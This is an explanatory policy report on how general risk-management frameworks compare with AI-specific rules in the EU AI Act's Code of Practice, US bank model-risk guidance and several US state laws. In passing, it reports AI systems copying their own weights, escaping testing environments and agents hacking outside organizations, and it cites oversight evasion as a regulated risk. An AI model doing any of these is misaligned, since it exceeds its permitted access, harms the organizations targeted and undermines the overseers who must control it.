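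The draft standard prEN 18228 changes whose losses count, but that change has little to do with foundation models. A safety standard for toasters would also count burns to the customer, not just the manufacturer's legal bills. The draft keeps a process for AI in general, which applies equally to a lending system built on a language model and to a simpler machine-learning system that scores loan applications. It is therefore not evidence that the general risk process fails for foundation models.

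The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls harmonised standards "technology-neutral and performance-based". It also instructs CEN and CENELEC not to base them on ISO or IEC standards unless they can ensure compatibility with the Act's purpose and approach. The request covers only high-risk systems. The Joint Research Centre explains that this includes high-risk systems that contain general-purpose models, but not the duties on the models themselves.

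Neutrality is limited in practice because the Commission also asks for "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance, and lets the standards bodies add requirements for particular sectors and uses. The EU's rules for outside assessors are also partly technology-specific. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, adds a list of codes showing which types of AI system and which underlying technologies an assessment body is competent to check.

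### The Code of Practice, step by step

The practical detail for models is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary, with three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

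A provider that signs this chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk and applies it to each model. The framework is much like the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies already publish. The table shows which parts of the chapter come from general risk management and which its drafters added for models.

| Step | What the provider does | Inherited | Added for models |
|---|---|---|---|
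| Identification | Looks for systemic risks and describes how each could lead to harm | A structured search, followed by scenarios | Four risks that it must always assess |
| Analysis | Gathers evidence and estimates the probability and severity of harm | Literature, incident data, expert opinion and risk modelling | Model evaluations with strong elicitation, usually including outside evaluators |
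| Acceptance | Compares the risk with criteria and decides whether to proceed | Criteria written in advance and a recorded decision | Tiers based on model capabilities |
| Mitigation | Reduces the risk and checks whether it is now acceptable | Controls and a judgment of residual risk | Data filtering, refusal training, staged access and protection of the weights |
| Model report | Explains the assessment and the decision to the EU's AI Office | Record-keeping | Details of the model's behaviour and tests, with regular updates |
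| Incident report | Tells the authorities about serious harm and what it did in response | Monitoring and incident reporting, as for other hazardous products | Incidents such as a model copying its own weights to another computer |

The four compulsory risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The chapter also requires providers to search for other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights, so they can't stop at the dangers they already know how to test for.

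The analysis step includes several instructions that a careful reader of ISO 31000 would probably not think of. Evaluators need enough computing power, time and access to bring out the model's abilities, and they should match the effort a realistic attacker could make. The provider still has to estimate probability and severity, as a safety engineer would, but can express the estimate in words, scores or numbers. The chapter therefore doesn't specify how to convert a test score into a probability.

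To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a provider defines tiers of model capability and can add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be above what the model can currently do, and the provider must allow a safety margin. Company A could build a tier from the pair it worked out earlier, a score of 60% on a hacking benchmark and safeguards that stop 75% of attempts. To leave a margin, it might require those safeguards once the model scores 50%. It would also need a higher tier that its model hasn't reached. If A can't show that the risk is acceptable, it must not go ahead with development, release or use until it can.

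This rule is stronger than anything in ISO 31000, where accepting a risk is always an option. But A still sets its own limit, and the chapter contains no number the AI Office could check it against. A does have to justify its choice, so the office can at least question that justification.

The chapter sets deadlines, while ISO's general instruction to monitor and review does not. A provider normally sends the AI Office its model report by the release date and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten days.

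Every row of the table has an entry in both of the last two columns. The drafters evidently found that the general steps suited models, since they kept them, but also that the steps needed much added content. However, they had only about a year to write the chapter, and starting from an existing process was the obvious way to save time.

### Who has signed and what the EU can enforce

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the two European developers at the centre of the 2023 dispute, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the Act and have to show compliance another way.

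Signing a code of practice brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. In the 2026 amendments, the Parliament and Council note that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, although providers can rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

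The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office can now do so. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

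The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

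The rules for high-risk systems are further behind. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and later set a deadline of 31 August 2025, but the draft on risk management didn't go out for comment until May 2026.

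So the EU can already enforce the technology-specific rules, while companies are still waiting for the general ones. This suggests that general rules are not easier to write, though the two documents also had different tasks. A group of experts could finish a voluntary code without the consensus process that slows standards committees. CEN and CENELEC have to agree on a text that will carry a legal presumption and cover uses from exam scoring to robot-assisted surgery.

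### Too strict or too weak

Some companies think the code goes too far. Kroet (2025) reported Meta's view that it restricts innovation and that Europe is heading in the wrong direction. TechInformed reported that xAI described the parts it didn't sign as "overreach". xAI accepted the Safety and Security chapter, so its complaint is about transparency and copyright and is little evidence that model-specific risk management is excessive. Meta's objection is broader, since it rejected the whole code.

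Critics on the other side worry more about enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, who must examine models from companies with thousands of employees. Legislators seem to share the concern, because the 2026 amendments include a recital that the Commission should give the office enough staff, money and technical expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

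OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave these critics a concrete example. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. National authorities are also slow. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay affects the rules for systems more than those for models, because national authorities will handle most of the oversight of systems.

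The break-in also raised doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted this uncertainty and reported that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

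The text supports both readings. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. If the narrower reading prevails, the Act would not require a developer to tell the AI Office about serious harm caused by an unreleased model. ISO 31000 covers any activity, including a company's own test runs, but the company would not be fined for leaving them out.

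## How laws, bank supervisors and companies use the general frameworks

European legislators started with rules for AI systems and later added separate rules for general-purpose models. US bank supervisors already had guidance that covered every kind of model a bank used, but in April 2026 they excluded generative AI from it.

### What supervisors look for in a bank's model

Long before chatbots existed, banks relied on statistical models to price loans, spot fraud and estimate how much they could lose in a recession. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on the risks of depending on such models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

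The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce quantitative estimates from data. A bank judges each model's importance by its purpose and how much business depends on it, then checks the important ones more thoroughly. The guidance is voluntary and mostly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although supervisors can act against a bank that manages its models unsafely.

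This checking, called validation, has three parts. Reviewers assess whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense (conceptual soundness), compare its outputs with what actually happened (outcomes analysis), and keep monitoring it as conditions change. Suppose Bank B's loan-scoring model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, so B expects about 30 defaults. If 55 borrowers default in an ordinary year, bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason, and B should recalibrate or replace the model.

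In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other AI models. The agencies add in the same footnote that banks' general risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for anything the guidance excludes.

The table compares B's loan-scoring model with its customer-service assistant, which runs on Company A's foundation model.

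| What B checks | Loan-scoring model | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A probability of default | Text, which may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next |
| Purpose | One, which the developers state before they start | Clear for the assistant, but A trained the underlying model for many purposes |
| Conceptual soundness | Reviewers can examine the variables and assumptions | Reviewers can test answers but can rarely explain them, and can't inspect A's training data |
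| Outcomes analysis | Predicted defaults against actual ones | Quoted fees against the price list, but no later event settles whether an explanation was clear |
| Monitoring | B decides when the model changes | A may update its model between two of B's reviews |

The guidance fits foundation models poorly, but the agencies had already dealt with several of these difficulties. They accept that comparing a model with others may be more practical than reviewing its theory, and they state that the principles still apply when a supplier keeps its code and data secret. They also allow a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent and the bank limits its use. The definition of a model is a bigger obstacle because it requires the output to be a quantitative estimate, which a paragraph explaining an overdraft fee is not.

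But the agencies gave novelty and speed of change as their reasons, not the definition. Suppose B replaced its loan-scoring model with a language model that reads the whole application and returns a probability of default. The output would be the same kind of number, and B could still compare it with actual defaults, but the footnote appears to exclude the new model because it is generative AI. The detailed guidance that covered the old model would then not apply, and B would have only general principles for a model it understands less well.

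### Relief or a gap

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change. She said supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that technologies like AI may need a different approach. In the meantime, she expects banks' other risk management practices to support their use of generative AI.

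*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion column in American Banker, presents the exclusion as an honest admission that fixed rules can't keep up. It argues that validating these tools before use is "nearly impossible" because suppliers keep updating them and employees keep finding new uses for them. It adds that a bank that waited for full validation might have to fight AI-assisted hackers without AI of its own. This worry is reasonable for a general assistant on every employee's laptop, but overstated for B's narrow assistant, because B can test a particular version on fee questions and test again when A changes it.

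Another column, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that the old guidance didn't fit but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' models underestimated how far losses would move together, and too few people could challenge the models. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and limits on its performance. That arrangement is harder to maintain when several AI agents work in sequence, each using the previous one's output, because a mistake can pass through all of them before anyone sees it.

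The two columnists agree that banks remain responsible for generative AI but disagree about whether general principles give a bank enough guidance. A large bank that followed the 2011 guidance for 15 years already has a list of its models and people trained to challenge them, and can extend both to an AI assistant. A bank that is starting now has only the footnote's instruction to apply its general practices, and few people would work out from that how often to retest a model that someone else can update.

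### What the supervisors did next

The agencies soon began to address the gap. The OCC's covering bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Examiners were already asking about AI by then. According to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026), routine examinations now include detailed questions about governance, suppliers and kill switches.

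State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for their examiners, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal exclusion, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

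On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued the main follow-up, a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control, testing and suppliers. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance covers other AI.

The OCC nevertheless tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and doesn't require banks to decide separately how much AI risk they will accept. For example, a wrongful loan refusal is a compliance risk whether a clerk or a language model caused it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC calls its approach "technology-neutral". Although the document is about one technology, the term fits how the OCC suggests ranking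 uses of AI. Banks may rank them by the possible consequences, how much authority the AI is given and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated the AI is. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Bank B could use this ranking immediately. Its assistant can look up balances but can't move money. If B let it make transfers, B should move the assistant to a higher tier, even though the model's weights and benchmark scores would stay the same. The ranking is much less useful to Company A, which doesn't know what permissions its customers will grant and also has to worry about what the model could teach a criminal.

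Other parts of the framework require knowledge of the technology. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how a bank may adapt the principles of model risk management to systems that give different answers to the same question or that suppliers update continuously. The bank may also treat each tool an agent can reach as something an attacker could exploit. The OCC therefore kept the general categories of risk and added a supplement that it plans to revise regularly, much as NIST did with its profiles.

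The supplement is for examiners, and the OCC states that it creates no expectations for banks, so B still has no guidance addressed to it on validating the assistant. Banks will probably still read the supplement closely, since it shows what an examiner may raise. The agencies have also proposed new guidance on suppliers and other third parties, which would matter to any bank that buys its models. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the proposal as principles-based and non-binding, with comments open until 16 December.

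### What state laws do with the frameworks

Bank guidance lets companies choose their methods. State legislators have attached legal consequences to frameworks in quite different ways.

| | Texas | California | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | AI systems that people develop, deploy or offer in the state | The largest foundation models | Automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers |
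| Role of general frameworks | Part of one defence against liability | Developers describe how they approach incorporating standards | No codified defence for following them |
| Duties specific to foundation models | None | Thresholds, protection of weights, assessment of internal use and others | None |

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (H.B. 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as deploying a system to encourage people to commit crimes. The attorney general is the main enforcer, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. A violation that a court decides cannot be corrected can bring a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. If the attorney general recommends it, a state agency can then also fine a company it licenses up to $100,000, or suspend or revoke the licence.

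A company can avoid liability if it discovers the violation itself, but in some cases it must also be following a recognized framework such as NIST's. Suppose an employee at a software firm deliberately sets up a chatbot to encourage users to commit fraud. If the firm finds this through red-team testing, it has a defence whether or not it follows any framework. If it finds this through an ordinary internal review, it has a defence only if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognized framework for managing AI risk. If the attorney general finds the problem first, following the profile doesn't provide this defence.

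The defence is therefore narrower than a general reward for using the NIST AI RMF. It is also vague, because NIST wrote the profile as 212 suggestions, many of them irrelevant to any given company, and the statute doesn't define substantial compliance with them. Legislators named the latest version, so NIST can change what companies must do to qualify by revising it. The alternative route probably includes ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, which are about AI. It may not include ISO 31000, the most technology-agnostic of these frameworks, because the alternative must be a risk management framework "for artificial intelligence systems".

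Texas also treats a federally insured bank as complying with the ban on intentional discrimination if the bank complies with all banking laws. For B, general banking law replaces the AI rule on that point.

The California Legislature took almost the opposite approach in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it.

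The framework has to cover ten subjects. The first is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Governor of California (2025) summarized this as describing how the company has incorporated them, but the statute requires less. A developer could write that it studied ISO 31000 and the NIST AI RMF and took very little from either. That answer would be public, and it would have to be truthful because the law prohibits materially false statements about the developer's framework.

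Most of the other nine subjects would make little sense for a chlorine tank. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. California's legislators evidently did not expect a reference to general standards to lead developers to cover these. But they let each developer decide the content, much as ISO lets each organization set its own risk criteria, so the law sets no capability threshold that a model must stay below.

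The statute does define catastrophic risk, using "risk" in the safety sense. A single incident of certain kinds must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. One of those kinds includes cyberattacks, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Company A's main worry in the earlier example, criminals who direct a model to help them break into small firms, would mostly fall outside that category even if the total losses were large. A company that used the statute as its risk register would miss this risk, whereas ISO 31000 doesn't limit which risks a company considers in this way.

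The law is stricter than ISO 31000 about timing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still revise a threshold shortly before its next assessment, but it would have to justify the change publicly.

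New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.

Colorado has moved away from the general frameworks. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have given companies a legal defence linked to the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a new law, signed on 14 May, will replace the Act on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The new law gives consumers information and rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says it drops the earlier Act's requirement for impact assessments. GLACIS (2026)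 notes that following NIST or ISO is still sound practice in Colorado but is no longer a defence written into the law.

Colorado's new law refers to "automated decision-making technology" where the old one referred to artificial intelligence, so its wording depends less on a particular technology. But it also requires less risk management. Legislators can make a law more technology-neutral by focusing on the effect on a person, such as a refused loan, and letting companies manage the risk however they like. This works better for a refused loan, which the applicant notices, than for a dangerous capability that nobody outside the developer knows about.

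### Certificates beside frontier frameworks

Large developers often use a general standard and a model-specific policy together. For example, Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited auditor had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, and it also maintains its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, and the company chooses which parts of its business to include. The auditor returns, usually once a year, to check that the management system still works. Certification does not involve deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how well the safeguards must work if it could. Anthropic's own policy covers those questions, which matter most for catastrophic risks, but Anthropic writes and amends that policy itself, so the policy is checked less independently than the certificate.

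Anthropic's experience suggests that neither can replace direct checks on safeguards. Its classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for nearly a year, starting in May 2025, about four months after it announced the certificate. The audit may still have been careful, since auditors examine samples and the certificate may not have covered the affected platforms. But the gap shows why a customer like Bank B shouldn't take a certificate as evidence that a particular filter is running. B would learn more from a recent test of the filter on the channel it uses.

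### Scores, gaps and missing outcomes

SaferAI, the research organization behind Campos's criticism of company policies, has tried to measure how well developers manage risk. Its July 2025 ratings put Anthropic highest at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. Anthropic's score is close to the 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave it using their 65 criteria. Both assessments draw on the same group's account of good risk management, so their agreement supports the scores less than two independent assessments would.

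In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues audited the NIST AI RMF, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They found 136 security concerns across the three and calculated that NIST's framework fails to address about 69% of the risks they identified.

That percentage depends on which risks the researchers chose to list and how they divided them. Splitting one unaddressed attack into three would raise the percentage without any change to the framework. The comparison is also strict for a document that NIST meant to be general, since NIST publishes much of its technical advice on attacks separately. The audit is useful for a company that planned to rely on the AI RMF alone for security, but it provides little evidence about companies that also use a detailed security standard.

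None of these studies links the use of a framework to fewer incidents. SaferAI rated companies on what they have in place on paper, and Madhavan and colleagues examined texts. Companies with higher scores could have fewer incidents, but a company could also raise its score by writing better documents.

It would be difficult to find out whether following a framework reduces AI incidents. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious AI incident in a given year, and following a framework halves that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 companies that follow the framework and 2,300 that don't. Only a dozen or so developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which is too few for a study of this kind. Researchers would also have to account for bias, because careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework, and companies with good monitoring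 find and report more of their own incidents.

Banks are more promising to study because there are thousands of them and examiners visit them regularly. The 2011 guidance was in force for 15 years, long enough to compare banks that followed it closely with banks that didn't. When the agencies replaced it, they cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but gave no figures on whether the banks that followed it had lost less money through faulty models.
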